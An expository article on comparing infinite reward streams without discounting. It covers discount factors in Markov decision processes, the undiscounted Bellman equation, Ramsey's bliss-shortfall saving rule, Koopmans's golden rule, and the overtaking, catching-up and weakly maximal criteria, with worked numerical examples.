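# Comparing infinite reward streams without discounting: overtaking, catching-up and total-reward criteria

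## Reward streams, policies and three ways an undiscounted sum can fail

An infinite reward stream is an endless sequence of numbers, one for each time step, recording how good or bad things are at that step. Economists use such streams to describe the welfare of successive generations, operations researchers to describe a factory or fishery with no planned closing date, and AI researchers to describe what a learning agent receives as it acts. Choosing between courses of action with no end date requires ranking the streams they would produce. The usual method is discounting, which shrinks each reward a little for every step of delay and then adds everything up. Some people have reasons to count a reward in a thousand years exactly as much as the same reward tomorrow, but adding up the unshrunk rewards often gives no usable answer. Since the 1920s, economists and mathematicians have worked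 out several substitutes, which differ in the streams they can rank and in whether a best option exists.

### Streams, decision processes and policies

A reward stream is a sequence u = (u₁, u₂, u₃, …). Its running total up to date T is the sum of the first T rewards. For example, the stream (3, 0, 1, 1, 1, …) has running totals 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, and so on. Every running total is finite, so problems can arise only as T goes to infinity.

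Reward streams usually come from choices, and the standard model of choice over time is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. Rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the date or how the agent reached that state. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Decision Processes*, gives the example of a robot on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot picks a direction and moves that way with probability 0.7, or in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Bumping into the outer wall gives a reward of −1. One square gives a reward of 10, after which the robot moves to a random corner and continues, so the process never ends.

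A policy is a rule that picks an action at each step. In general, it may use the date and everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy uses only the current state, so the robot picks the same direction whenever it is on a given square. A policy and a starting state together determine an expected reward for every date. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) therefore ranks policies by ranking their streams of expected rewards.

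### What a discount factor buys, and what it costs

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ (gamma), which is at most 1. The discounted value of a stream is u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, and "undiscounted" means γ equals 1.

The constant stream (1, 1, 1, …) has discounted value S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. The terms after the first add up to γS, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). This is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If every reward in a stream is at most M in absolute value, the stream's discounted value is at most M/(1 − γ) in absolute value. At γ = 1 the formula divides by zero, and the running totals 1, 2, 3, … grow without bound.

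But discounting gives almost no weight to the far future. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. In the constant stream, all the rewards from that point on have a total discounted value of about 0.004, so an agent with this discount factor would give them all up for a single immediate reward of 0.005. Raising γ to 0.999 only delays the problem, because rewards about 10,000 steps away then have the same weight.

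Discounting can also change which action looks best in a problem that has a finite answer without it. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with two options: a route that reaches a goal in five steps costing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or a loop that continues for ever at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, the route costs 15 and the loop's cost is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route costs about 11.4 and the loop costs 10, so the optimal choice is to stay in the loop and never reach the goal. A factor of 0.95 makes the route optimal again, but choosing a factor that does so requires knowing the costs in advance.

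One reason to discount is that the agent may stop at any step. The discount factor can represent its probability of surviving each step, so a factor of 0.99 means a 1% chance of stopping each time (*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*). According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), discounting is reasonable under this interpretation and in economic problems, but hard to justify in many realistic AI domains.

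The survival reading also doesn't guarantee a finite expected total if the risk of stopping is unknown. A known risk of 1% per step gives an expected length of 100 steps. But Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, considers a constant, unknown risk that is equally likely to take any value between zero and some ceiling. A risk of h per step gives an expected length of about 1/h, and the average of 1/h over an interval that reaches down to zero is infinite. So someone who is sure that the future will end can still face an infinite expected duration, and with it an infinite expected total.

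### Lower limits, upper limits and least upper bounds

Two mathematical concepts come up constantly in this subject, and both describe numbers that a sequence or set approaches but may not reach.

In the sequence −2, 1.5, −1.33, 1.25, −1.2, 1.17, …, the term at position T has size 1 + 1/T and the signs alternate. The sequence has no limit because it keeps moving between values near −1 and values near 1, but it has an upper limit of 1 and a lower limit of −1. The upper limit is the largest value that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often, and the lower limit is the smallest such value. The early extremes of 1.5 and −2 do not affect either. Both limits always exist if infinite values are allowed, and a sequence has an ordinary limit exactly when the two are equal. A lower limit of at least zero means that, for any positive margin, the sequence eventually never falls below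 zero by more than that margin.

The other distinction is between a maximum and a least upper bound. The set {0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …} has no maximum, since every member is followed by a larger one. Its least upper bound is 1, the smallest number that no member exceeds. If the set also included 1, then 1 would be its maximum. The optimal value of a state in a decision process is the least upper bound of the state's values under all policies, and the definition does not guarantee that some policy attains it.

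### Three failures of the plain sum

The simplest failure is that the sum can rank two streams as equal when one is clearly better. As Ord points out, (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) both sum to infinity, although the second is better at every step. Standard summation has only one positive infinity, so all streams that sum to it tie, including (0, 1, 1, 1, …). Any policy that eventually collects 1 per step forever is therefore optimal by the plain sum, even if it collects nothing for the first million steps.

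Running totals can also alternate for ever. The stream (1, −1, 1, −1, …) has running totals 1, 0, 1, 0, …, with a lower limit of 0, an upper limit of 1 and no sum. Ord's example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, which grow in size but tend to neither plus infinity nor minus infinity. The sum is therefore undefined in the standard theory.

When all rewards are non-negative, the running total of a single stream cannot oscillate, but the difference between two streams' running totals can. Jonsson gives a decision process, adapted from work by Denardo and Miller, in which one action leads to the stream (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and the other to (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), where c is a parameter. When c = 1, both streams sum to infinity, and the running total of the first minus that of the second is 1, −1, 1, −1, and so on. This happens even though the process has only three states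 and no randomness.

In the remaining case every sum is finite and there is still no best choice. Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, works through several versions of a problem about a blackmailer. In one of them the blackmailer demands an amount u in each period, where u is greater than 0 and at most 1. With probability u the victim refuses, pays nothing, and the process ends. Otherwise the victim pays u and the same situation comes round again. Demanding 0.5 every time produces the expected stream (0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, …), which sums to 0.5. Demanding 0.1 produces (0.09, 0.081, 0.0729, …), which sums to 0.9. In general the expected total V satisfies

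V = (1 − u)u + (1 − u)V,

and so V = 1 − u. A smaller demand is always better, the least upper bound is 1, and no demand reaches it. Changing the demand from period to period does not help either.

Allowing u = 0 doesn't help either. A blackmailer who demands nothing never collects anything, so the policy that the better and better policies approach is worth 0. Discounting solves this problem, with its usual drawback. With γ = 0.99 the best demand is 1/11, because smaller demands bring in money more slowly and later payments are now worth less. With γ = 0.9999 the best demand is 1/101. As γ rises to 1 the best demand falls towards zero, and at γ = 1 there is no best demand.

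### The optimality equation

Dynamic programming, the standard way of solving decision processes, rests on an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Write V(s) for the optimal value of state s. Then, when the sets of states and actions are finite and γ is below 1,

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: the value of a state is the best one can get by adding the immediate reward for an action to the discounted expected value of wherever that action leads. The attraction is that a search over endless plans becomes one equation for each state.

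With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, this equation has exactly one bounded solution. If V and W are both bounded solutions, let D be the largest gap between them at any state. The rewards and probabilities are the same for both, so the right-hand sides differ only through the next state's value, which γ multiplies, and the gap between them is at most γD. Since the right-hand sides equal V and W, D is also at most γD, so D must be zero. The solution can be computed by starting with any bounded guess and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. By the same argument, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, it takes 688 rounds to guarantee an error a thousand times smaller.

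At γ = 1 the argument shows only that D is at most D, which rules out nothing. For a state where the agent can only stay put and earn zero, the equation is V = V, which every number solves. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, find the same problem when measuring how alike two states are. The solution is unique when γ is below 1, but there may be infinitely many solutions at 1. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, show that an agent can also choose an action that attains the maximum at every step and still do badly, for instance by always putting off a reward that will be just as large tomorrow. The solution is still unique in some special cases. *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers one of them, a process that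 is certain to reach a final, reward-free state whatever the policy.

### A short guide to the repairs

One remedy is to subtract a reference level before adding. Frank Ramsey did this in 1928, measuring how far each period falls short of the best attainable level. The streams (0, 2, 2, 2, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) both have infinite sums, but with 2 as the reference level, their total shortfalls are 2 and 0.

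Another approach is to compare running totals date by date instead of summing to infinity. The stream (2, 2, 2, …) has a larger running total than (1, 1, 1, …) at every date, so it ranks higher. The overtaking and catching-up rules are based on this idea. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) credits the catching-up rule to Atsumi and von Weizsäcker, who both published in 1965. Comparing running totals does not rank Jonsson's alternating pair.

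Averaging the running totals makes the two streams comparable. When c = 1, the differences between the totals are 1, −1, 1, −1, …, which average to zero, so the streams tie. Any larger c makes the second stream better. Averaging the rewards themselves instead would ignore every finite gain or loss.

A closely related method is to discount first and then let γ rise to 1. The stream (1, −1, 1, −1, …) has the discounted value 1/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2, the same as the average of its running totals 1, 0, 1, 0, …. According to Jonsson, this method and the averaging of running totals always give the same optimal policies when there are finitely many states and actions.

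The last approach keeps the sum but restricts the rewards. If no reward is negative, the running total never falls, and if no reward is positive, it never rises, so in both cases it has a limit, possibly an infinite one. Lee and Ryu trace the non-negative model to Blackwell in 1967 and the non-positive model to Strauch in 1966. The restriction stops a single stream's total from alternating, but there may still be no best policy, as in the blackmailer example, where all rewards are non-negative.

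## Ramsey's method: adding up the shortfall from the best attainable level

The oldest of these repairs came from the practical question of how much of its income a nation should save. Saving more means consuming less now and more later. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, refused to give later generations less weight, writing that discounting their enjoyment is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Cai and Nitta's *Treating the Future Equally* collects similar remarks by the economists Arthur Pigou, Roy Harrod and Robert Solow.

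Ramsey may not have held this view in every context. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, discusses an earlier after-dinner talk Ramsey gave to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society, that seems to contradict it. Dasgupta finds Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation most convincing, which is that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper was about the rate for public decisions.

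### The saving problem and the idea of bliss

Time is continuous in Ramsey's model, so rewards become rates per year and integrals replace sums. The economy has a stock of capital k that produces income f(k) per year. People consume c per year and add the rest to the stock, so capital grows at the rate f(k) − c. Consumption gives utility U(c) per year, and each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before. Ramsey also subtracted the unpleasantness of work from utility, but the argument still works if the amount of work is fixed.

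The model has a constant population with constant tastes, and no inventions except those that accumulation brings about. It also has no wars or earthquakes that destroy capital, the omission Ramsey considered most serious.

The integral of U(c) over all future time is usually infinite, so Ramsey measured utility down from the top. Let B, which Ramsey called bliss, be the highest attainable rate of utility. An economy might reach bliss because more capital stops adding to income, or because people already have everything they can enjoy. Or utility might climb towards a ceiling for ever without touching it, in which case B is the ceiling. The aim is then to make the total shortfall,

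∫ (B − U(c)) dt,

as small as possible.

If a plan stays some fixed distance below bliss for ever, its total shortfall is infinite, so any plan with a finite shortfall beats it. When two plans both have finite shortfalls, B cancels out, and the difference between the shortfalls is the limit of the difference between the two running totals of utility. The method therefore removes an infinite amount that both plans share, without adding any new value judgements.

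But the method works only if the reference level is exactly right. Suppose utility can approach 2 but never exceed it. With a reference level of 2.001, every plan falls short by at least 0.001 a year for ever, so all the totals are infinite again. With 1.999, every plan that approaches 2 has an infinite surplus. Even with the correct level, a plan stuck at utility 1 ties with a plan stuck at utility 0, because both shortfalls are infinite. Such ties don't matter if we only want to find the best plan and some plan has a finite shortfall.

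### The saving rule

Finding the plan with the smallest shortfall looks hard, because consumption today changes what is available on every later date. Ramsey got round this by replacing time with capital as the variable. If capital rises steadily, it passes through each level once, so a plan can specify consumption at each level of capital instead of at each date. Moving from k to k + dk takes a time dt = dk / (f(k) − c), and the total shortfall becomes

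∫ (B − U(c)) / (f(k) − c) dk.

The integral runs from the initial stock up to the stock that bliss requires, which may be infinite. Consumption at one level of capital now affects the integrand at that level and nowhere else, so it is enough to minimise the integrand separately at each k. Consuming more reduces the shortfall per year but also slows down saving, so the economy spends longer at that level. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero, and clearing the denominator, gives

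B − U(c) − (f(k) − c) U′(c) = 0,

where U′(c) is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The left-hand side increases with c as long as the economy is saving, because marginal utility falls, so this point is a minimum. Rearranged, it is Ramsey's rule:

(f(k) − c) U′(c) = B − U(c).

Saving times marginal utility equals bliss minus current utility.

John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a shorter way to derive the same rule. Suppose a nation ought to save £z this year but spends one of those pounds instead. It gains U′(c) in utility, but it needs an extra 1/z of a year to reach the capital it would have had, so it reaches bliss that much later. It therefore spends an extra 1/z of a year at its current utility, U(c), instead of at bliss, B, and loses (B − U(c))/z. Under the best plan the gain equals the loss, so U′(c) = (B − U(c))/z, which is Ramsey's rule.

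The return on capital does not appear in the rule. It can affect how much a nation should save only by changing the level of bliss, B. For a given income and value of B, a nation should save the same amount whether capital yields 1% or 10% a year.

Ramsey illustrated his rule with a family that has an income of £500 a year. In his invented table of utilities, £200 of consumption gives 3 units, £500 gives 5, and £5,000 gives 8, which is bliss. If the family spends £200, it falls 5 units short of bliss. Marginal utility at £200 is about 1/60 of a unit per pound, so saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

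### A case where the answer is half

Take U(c) = −1/c. Utility is always negative and rises towards zero as consumption grows, so B = 0. Marginal utility is 1/c². With income y, the rule says

(y − c)/c² = 1/c,

which gives y − c = c. The nation should save half its income, however rich or poor it is.

The same calculation works for utility functions of the form U(c) = −1/c^(s−1), where s is now a curvature parameter greater than 1. The higher s is, the faster marginal utility falls as people get richer. Bliss is still zero, and the rule becomes (s − 1)(y − c) = c, so the share of income saved is 1/s, or a third when s = 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) applies the formula to parameters that the economist William Cline chose in 1992 for a study of climate change. With his s = 1.5 and no discounting, the saving rate is 67%.

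The derivation assumed that some plan has a finite total shortfall. This holds when output is proportional to capital and s is above 1. If capital yields a fraction μ of itself each year and the nation saves the share 1/s of its income, then income and consumption both grow at the rate μ/s. The shortfall 1/c^(s−1) therefore shrinks exponentially at the rate μ(s − 1)/s, so its integral is finite.

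For example, suppose s = 2, the return is 5% a year and initial capital is 20, so that income starts at 1. If the nation saves half its income, consumption starts at 0.5 and grows by 2.5% a year. The shortfall starts at 2 and shrinks by 2.5% a year, for a total of 2/0.025 = 80. Saving either a fifth or four fifths gives a total of 125. If the nation saves nothing, the shortfall is 1 every year forever, so the total is infinite.

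The best plan needs the right starting level of consumption as well as the right growth rate. A nation that consumes 0.6 at first and lets consumption grow by 2.5% a year runs out of capital after about 72 years. One that starts at 0.4 with the same growth rate consumes a fifth less than it could on every date and accumulates capital that it never uses. Shifting a little consumption between two nearby dates would improve neither plan, so a test based only on such shifts can't distinguish them from the best one. The reference to bliss in Ramsey's rule fixes the starting level.

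### Logarithmic utility and the plan that never consumes

As s falls towards 1, the share saved, 1/s, rises towards 100%. The case s = 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, U(c) = log c, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. This utility has no upper limit, so there is no bliss level from which to measure a shortfall. If output is proportional to capital, there is also no best plan.

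Keep the 5% return and the initial capital of 20. A nation that saves half its income starts by consuming 0.5, and its consumption grows by 2.5% a year. A nation that saves 90% starts at 0.1 and grows by 4.5%. The second nation is far worse off for decades, but its running total of utility moves ahead after about 161 years, and the lead then grows without limit. Saving 99% overtakes saving 90% after about 1,023 years, and saving 99.9% overtakes saving 99% after about 10,000. The running total up to date T contains a term proportional to T² that increases with the share saved, while the loss from starting at a lower level grows only in proportion to T. The faster-growing plan therefore always ends up with the higher running total. But the limit of these plans, which is to save everything and never consume, is the worst plan of all because its utility is minus infinity on every date.

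Varying the share over time doesn't produce a best plan either. Under a best plan, moving a little consumption from one date to another could not bring any gain. A unit saved for a year grows by 5%, and with logarithmic utility an extra unit is worth 1/c, so consumption would also have to grow by 5% a year. Capital left alone grows at the same rate, so each year's consumption uses up an equal amount of the original stock. A nation that starts by consuming 0.01 units a year uses up 0.01 of its original 20 units each year and has nothing left after 2,000 years, and starting with lower consumption would only delay this.

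With a discount rate, there is again a best saving rate, but it is hard to accept. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 0.1% a year, which the economist Nicholas Stern used in a 2007 review of climate change, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates a saving rate of 98%. At 0.01% the same formula gives 99.8%. As the discount rate approaches zero, the best saving rate approaches 100%, which is worthless because nothing is ever consumed. The best choices in the blackmailer example also converge on a worthless one.

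Ramsey dismissed the possibility that utility might rise without limit because he thought economic causes alone could never produce more than a finite rate of enjoyment. His method depends on this assumption about utility, which may well be true of people.

Even when utility has a ceiling, the total shortfall may be infinite, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Sukhamoy Chakravarty in 1962. For example, let U(c) = −1/log c for consumption above a subsistence level of 1, again with output proportional to capital. Utility has a ceiling of zero. But consumption can't keep growing faster than exponentially, so log c grows at most in proportion to time and the shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/t. The integral of 1/t is infinite, so every plan has an infinite total shortfall. Ramsey's saving rule, which was meant to minimise that total, still picks out a plan here, and a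 date-by-date comparison of running totals shows that this plan does at least as well in the long run as any other.

### Growing populations and the golden rule

Ramsey assumed a constant population. Koopmans (1965), in *On the concept of optimal economic growth*, let it grow at a steady rate for ever and replaced bliss with a reference level that doesn't require anyone to be satiated.

When the population grows, some saving goes to equipping the additional people. Suppose output per head is the square root of capital per head, and the population grows by 2% a year. With 400 units of capital per head, output is 20, and the upkeep needed to hold capital per head constant is 2% of 400, or 8, which leaves 12 to consume. With 900 units, output is 30 and upkeep is 18, which again leaves 12. Consumption is highest at 625 units, where output is 25 and upkeep and consumption are both 12.5. Economists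 call the path that stays at this level the golden rule. It gives the highest consumption per head that the economy can sustain indefinitely, and the return on an extra unit of capital equals the population's growth rate.

Holding more capital than this forever is wasteful. The economy with 900 units per head could consume 275 of them immediately and then 12.5 a year instead of 12. In *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, Ray gives the general result that if a path's capital stays above the golden rule by some margin in the long run, another path from the same start offers at least as much consumption at every date and more at some.

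Koopmans took the utility of consumption per head, subtracted its golden rule value, and integrated the difference. For a given economy, no plan's running total can exceed the golden rule's by more than a fixed amount, because consuming more than the golden rule amount for long means running down a finite stock of capital. For every feasible plan, the total difference either settles at a finite number, in which case Koopmans called the plan eligible, or goes to minus infinity. Any eligible plan is better than any ineligible one, and exactly one eligible plan is best. It moves steadily towards the golden rule, from below if the economy starts with too little capital per head and from above if it starts with too much.

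Koopmans found this easier to imagine than bliss. The assumptions also have the technical advantage of allowing utility to rise without limit as consumption rises, so they cover logarithmic utility. The never-consume problem doesn't arise because returns to capital diminish and consumption per head can't grow for ever. Koopmans noted that Jan Tinbergen and Chakravarty had already encountered the lack of an optimum in models where output rises in proportion to capital alone.

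Von Weizsäcker's catching-up rule, from the same year, needs neither a reference level nor a convergent total.

### Discount rates of zero and below

Koopmans then considered other discount rates, including negative ones, which give later utility more weight than earlier utility. In this model, zero is the smallest rate for which a best plan exists.

To see why, suppose everyone on the golden rule path gives up one unit of consumption for a short period. The return on capital equals the population's growth rate, so the invested units grow as fast as the population, and any later generation can consume one extra unit per head for an equally short period. If the discount rate is zero, it makes no difference which generation does so, but if the rate is negative, the extra unit counts for more the later it is consumed, so waiting is always better and nobody ever consumes it. Koopmans proved that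 the weighted total then has no upper bound, meaning that for any target, some plan's total eventually exceeds it and stays above it.

Few people would defend a negative discount rate as such, but many think every person should count equally, which implies one when the population is growing. Koopmans's totals count the utility of consumption per head, so a generation of ten billion has the same weight as a generation of one billion. Counting every person equally means multiplying each generation's utility by its size. If the population grows by 2% a year, this has the same effect as a discount rate of −2%, and Koopmans's model then has no best plan. One unit per head given up now could benefit twice as many people in 35 years and four times as many in 70. Ramsey had mentioned population growth only as a reason to save even more.

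Within this family of criteria, only discounting at a rate at least as high as the population's growth rate avoids this problem, and that means giving people less weight because they live later. Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future imposes "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

In the discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one participant accepted the mathematics but objected to the ethical conclusion drawn from it. The participant argued that if the economy has been optimising since the infinite past, positive discount rates fail as well and only zero is left. By Koopmans's reasoning, people would then have no choice about how to weigh the future, which the participant considered a fallacy. The objection has some force against drawing ethical conclusions from whether an optimum exists. It is less useful to a planner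 who starts on a definite date with a definite stock of capital, because that planner faces only an infinite future and still has no best plan at a negative discount rate.

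## Overtaking and catching-up: comparing running totals

The catching-up rule compares two plans by the difference between their running totals, without using Ramsey's reference level. Von Weizsäcker (1965) introduced a rule of this kind in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*. Atsumi independently used similar methods that year for a two-industry model, as von Weizsäcker (1966) noted in *Definition und Existenz optimaler Wachstumspfade*.

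### Definitions and names

Let D(T) be the running total of stream u up to date T minus that of stream v. Gale (1968), in *A Mathematical Theory of Optimal Economic Development*, distinguished two relations. Stream u overtakes v if D(T) is strictly positive at every date from some point on. It catches up with v if the lower limit of D(T) is at least zero, so u's total may stay below v's forever as long as the gap shrinks towards zero. A plan is catching-up optimal if it catches up with every available alternative.

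In some models no plan meets that standard. Brock (1968) therefore used a weaker one in *On Existence of Weakly Maximal Programs in Von Neumann Growth Models*, a report that became a journal article in 1970. A plan is weakly maximal if no alternative leads it by a fixed positive margin from some date on. Equivalently, the upper limit of D(T) must be at least zero against every alternative. The plan may fall behind repeatedly, as long as it keeps coming back level or arbitrarily close to level.

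The names are confusing because they vary between authors and fields. Von Weizsäcker credits Gale with the name "overtaking criterion", but many authors, including Brock, say "overtakes" where Gale said "catches up". Stern (1984), in *Criteria of optimality in the infinite-time optimal control problem*, noted that writers on control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, had used the same definitions under different names. "Strongly optimal" also has two meanings. Gale uses it for a plan that overtakes every other, while Schochetman and Smith (2004), in *Optimality Criteria for Deterministic Discrete Time Infinite Horizon Optimization*, use it for a plan with the smallest total cost, provided that total is finite.

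| Condition | Growth economics | Control theory | Decision processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit of D(T) at least 0 against one alternative | catches up (Gale); overtakes (Brock) | overtakes | overtakes |
| The same against every alternative | optimal; catching-up optimal | overtaking optimal | overtaking optimal |
| Upper limit of D(T) at least 0 against every alternative | weakly maximal | weakly overtaking optimal; sporadically catching-up optimal | weakly overtaking optimal |

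### How the verdicts differ

Four pairs of streams separate the rules.

| Stream u | Stream v | D(T) | Better by overtaking | Better by catching-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 2, 2, …) | (1, 1, 1, 1, …) | −1, 0, 1, 2, … | u | u |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | (0, 1, 0, 1, …) | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | no verdict | u |
| (1.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375, …) | (1, 1, 1, 1, …) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, … | u | tie |
| (2, 0, 2, 0, …) | (1, 2, 0, 2, …) | 1, −1, 1, −1, … | no verdict | no verdict |

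The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) catches up with (0, 1, 0, 1, …) without overtaking it, because their running totals are equal at every even date. The stream that starts with 1.5 overtakes (1, 1, 1, …), but its lead shrinks towards zero, so each stream catches up with the other. Neither rule ranks the last pair, Jonsson's alternating example.

Gaps of this kind are unavoidable because the difference between two running totals can be any sequence of numbers, including one that swings between 1 and −1 forever. So a plan can be unbeaten without being best. If Jonsson's two streams are the only options, neither is catching-up optimal, but both are weakly maximal.

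Weak maximality can also be very easy to satisfy. Schochetman and Smith compare a plan that costs 1 in every period with one that costs 2, 4, 8 and 16 in periods 1, 3, 7 and 15, and so on, and nothing in the other periods. The two total costs are equal after periods 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on. At all other times the second plan has cost more, and just after each payment it has cost twice as much (30 against 15 after period 15). The deficits after each payment grow without limit, yet the second plan is weakly maximal because the totals keep becoming equal again.

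### Counting the dates in a different order

Rearranging finitely many rewards within a stream never changes how it ranks against other streams, because its running total is unchanged from the last affected date onward. Rearranging infinitely many can change the ranking. For example, swapping the reward at each odd date in (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with the reward at the next date gives (0, 1, 0, 1, …), which ranks below the original stream under catching-up.

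The ranking can reverse even if the same rearrangement applies to both streams. Suppose u is better than v by 1 in periods 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, … and worse by 1 in periods 3, 5, 7, …. In calendar order, D(T) is 1, 2, 1, 2, …, so u overtakes v. If the order instead repeats a pattern of two periods in which u is worse followed by one in which it is better, it still includes every period exactly once, but D(T) falls towards minus infinity and v overtakes u.

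Von Weizsäcker discusses a similar example and credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with the point that counting in calendar order involves a hidden time preference, on top of any in the utilities themselves. The strictest alternative is to rank u above v only if u comes out ahead in every possible order. Von Weizsäcker proved that this holds exactly when v's advantages, summed over all the periods in which v is better, have a finite total and u's advantages have a larger one. The strict rule treats all periods alike, but it leaves far more pairs unranked. Von Weizsäcker thought calendar order fitted intuition better, since people find it easiest to think about infinitely many things in their natural sequence.

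### The turnpike argument

Leaving some pairs of plans unranked does no harm if one plan catches up with every other. Gale and Brock looked for conditions that guarantee such a plan in economies with many goods. In each period, a plan turns a bundle of inputs into a bundle of outputs, which supply the next period's inputs. The technology is convex, so any mixture of two feasible processes is also feasible. Utility is concave, so a mixture gives at least the corresponding average of the two utilities. The amounts of goods are bounded. The optimal steady state is the plan with the highest utility among those that repeat the same process for ever, and it is the counterpart of Koopmans's golden rule.

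A one-good economy shows how the proof works. Capital k produces output √k and is used up in doing so, and people divide the output between consumption c and the next period's capital. Utility is log c. In a steady state, consumption is √k − k, which is highest at k = 1/4, where output is 1/2 and consumption is 1/4.

Concavity implies that capital has a price p at which no process does better than the steady state. More precisely, for every feasible process,

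utility + p × (new capital − old capital) ≤ steady-state utility.

In the example p = 4. The amount by which the left-hand side falls short is the value loss of that period, and it is never negative. Adding up over T periods gives

running total − steady state's running total = p × (initial capital − current capital) − total value loss so far.

The first term on the right is bounded because capital is bounded. If initial capital is 1/4, this term never exceeds 1, so no plan ever gets more than 1 unit ahead of the steady state. The total value loss never decreases, so it either approaches a finite limit or goes to infinity. Every plan therefore either stays within a bounded distance of the steady state's running total or falls behind it without limit. Gale called plans of the first kind "good", and they correspond to Koopmans's "eligible" plans.

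Suppose also that utility is strictly concave at the steady state, so that mixing the steady-state process with a different one gives strictly more utility than the average of the two. Then the value loss is zero only at the steady state, and each period spent more than a given distance from it adds at least some fixed positive amount to the total loss. A good plan has a finite total loss, so it can include only finitely many such periods. If the total loss is 2 and each such period adds at least 0.05, there are at most 40 of them. Economists call this the turnpike property, after the motorway that a driver uses for most of a long journey even if it is not on the direct route.

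Good plans all end up close to the same capital, so the capital terms cancel, and the difference between two plans' running totals tends to the difference between their total losses. The plan with the smallest total loss therefore catches up with all the others. Such a plan exists because the set of feasible processes is closed and bounded, so any sequence of plans whose losses approach the least possible value has a subsequence that converges to a feasible plan with that loss.

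A good plan must also exist. Brock's conditions for this are that the economy can do nothing, can produce more of every good than it uses up, and can eventually make some of every good from its initial stocks. It can then close a fixed fraction of the gap to the steady state in each period, which keeps the total shortfall finite. Gale (1971), in *Correction to "On Optimal Development in a Multi-Sector Economy"*, fixed the original 1967 version of this step, which was missing absolute value signs. By Gale's 1967 theorem, with that correction, these conditions and strict concavity at the steady state guarantee a catching-up optimal plan.

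Whether an optimal plan exists also depends on the bounds on capital. Gale considers a one-good economy in which investing an extra unit always returns more than one unit, regardless of the existing capital. A catching-up optimal plan then exists if and only if utility is bounded above. For example, suppose capital doubles every period and utility equals consumption. Anyone who plans to consume an amount c at some date can instead wait one period and consume 2c, which raises total utility by c from then on. Every plan that includes consumption can therefore be improved by waiting, but never consuming is worse than any of them, so no plan is optimal. The same theorem explains why logarithmic utility had no best plan when output was proportional to capital.

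### When the steady state is unique but utility is linear

Strict concavity rules out a common class of models in which utility is proportional to the level of each activity. Brock showed that a weakly maximal plan exists without strict concavity if the optimal steady state is unique. Good plans need not converge in this case, because some movements away from the steady state cause no loss, but the average of a good plan's positions over time still converges to the steady state. No alternative can therefore lead the least-loss plan by a fixed margin from some date on, because the two plans' capital terms would have to differ by a fixed amount forever, while the averages of those terms converge to the same value.

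Brock also gave an example with no catching-up optimal plan. It has one good, one unit of labour and two activities. Per unit of labour, the first activity turns one unit of capital into two and produces no utility, while the second turns two units of capital into one and produces one unit of utility. In the optimal steady state, each activity uses half the labour, capital is 1.5 and utility is 1/2 per period.

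Another plan from the same starting capital runs capital down to 1 and then alternately doubles and halves it, producing utilities of 2/3, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Its running total minus the steady state's alternates between 1/6 and −1/3, so neither plan catches up with the other. Brock concluded that no plan from that starting point catches up with all the others. His example, which uses a very ordinary technology, is a counterexample to von Weizsäcker's 1965 conjecture that, under fairly general conditions, an optimal plan exists whenever an unbeaten one does. A year after making the conjecture, von Weizsäcker still knew of neither a proof nor a counterexample.

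Brock and Haurie (1976), in *On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon*, extended the theory to continuous-time control problems. Under general convexity assumptions, they proved that both catching-up optimal and weakly maximal paths exist, and that optimal paths converge to an optimal steady state. They also suspected that a continuous-time version of Brock's counterexample would need at least two kinds of capital. In Brock's example, a single stock jumps from one side of the steady-state level to the other. If the stock changed continuously, it would have to pass through that level, whereas two stocks can circle the steady state without ever reaching it.

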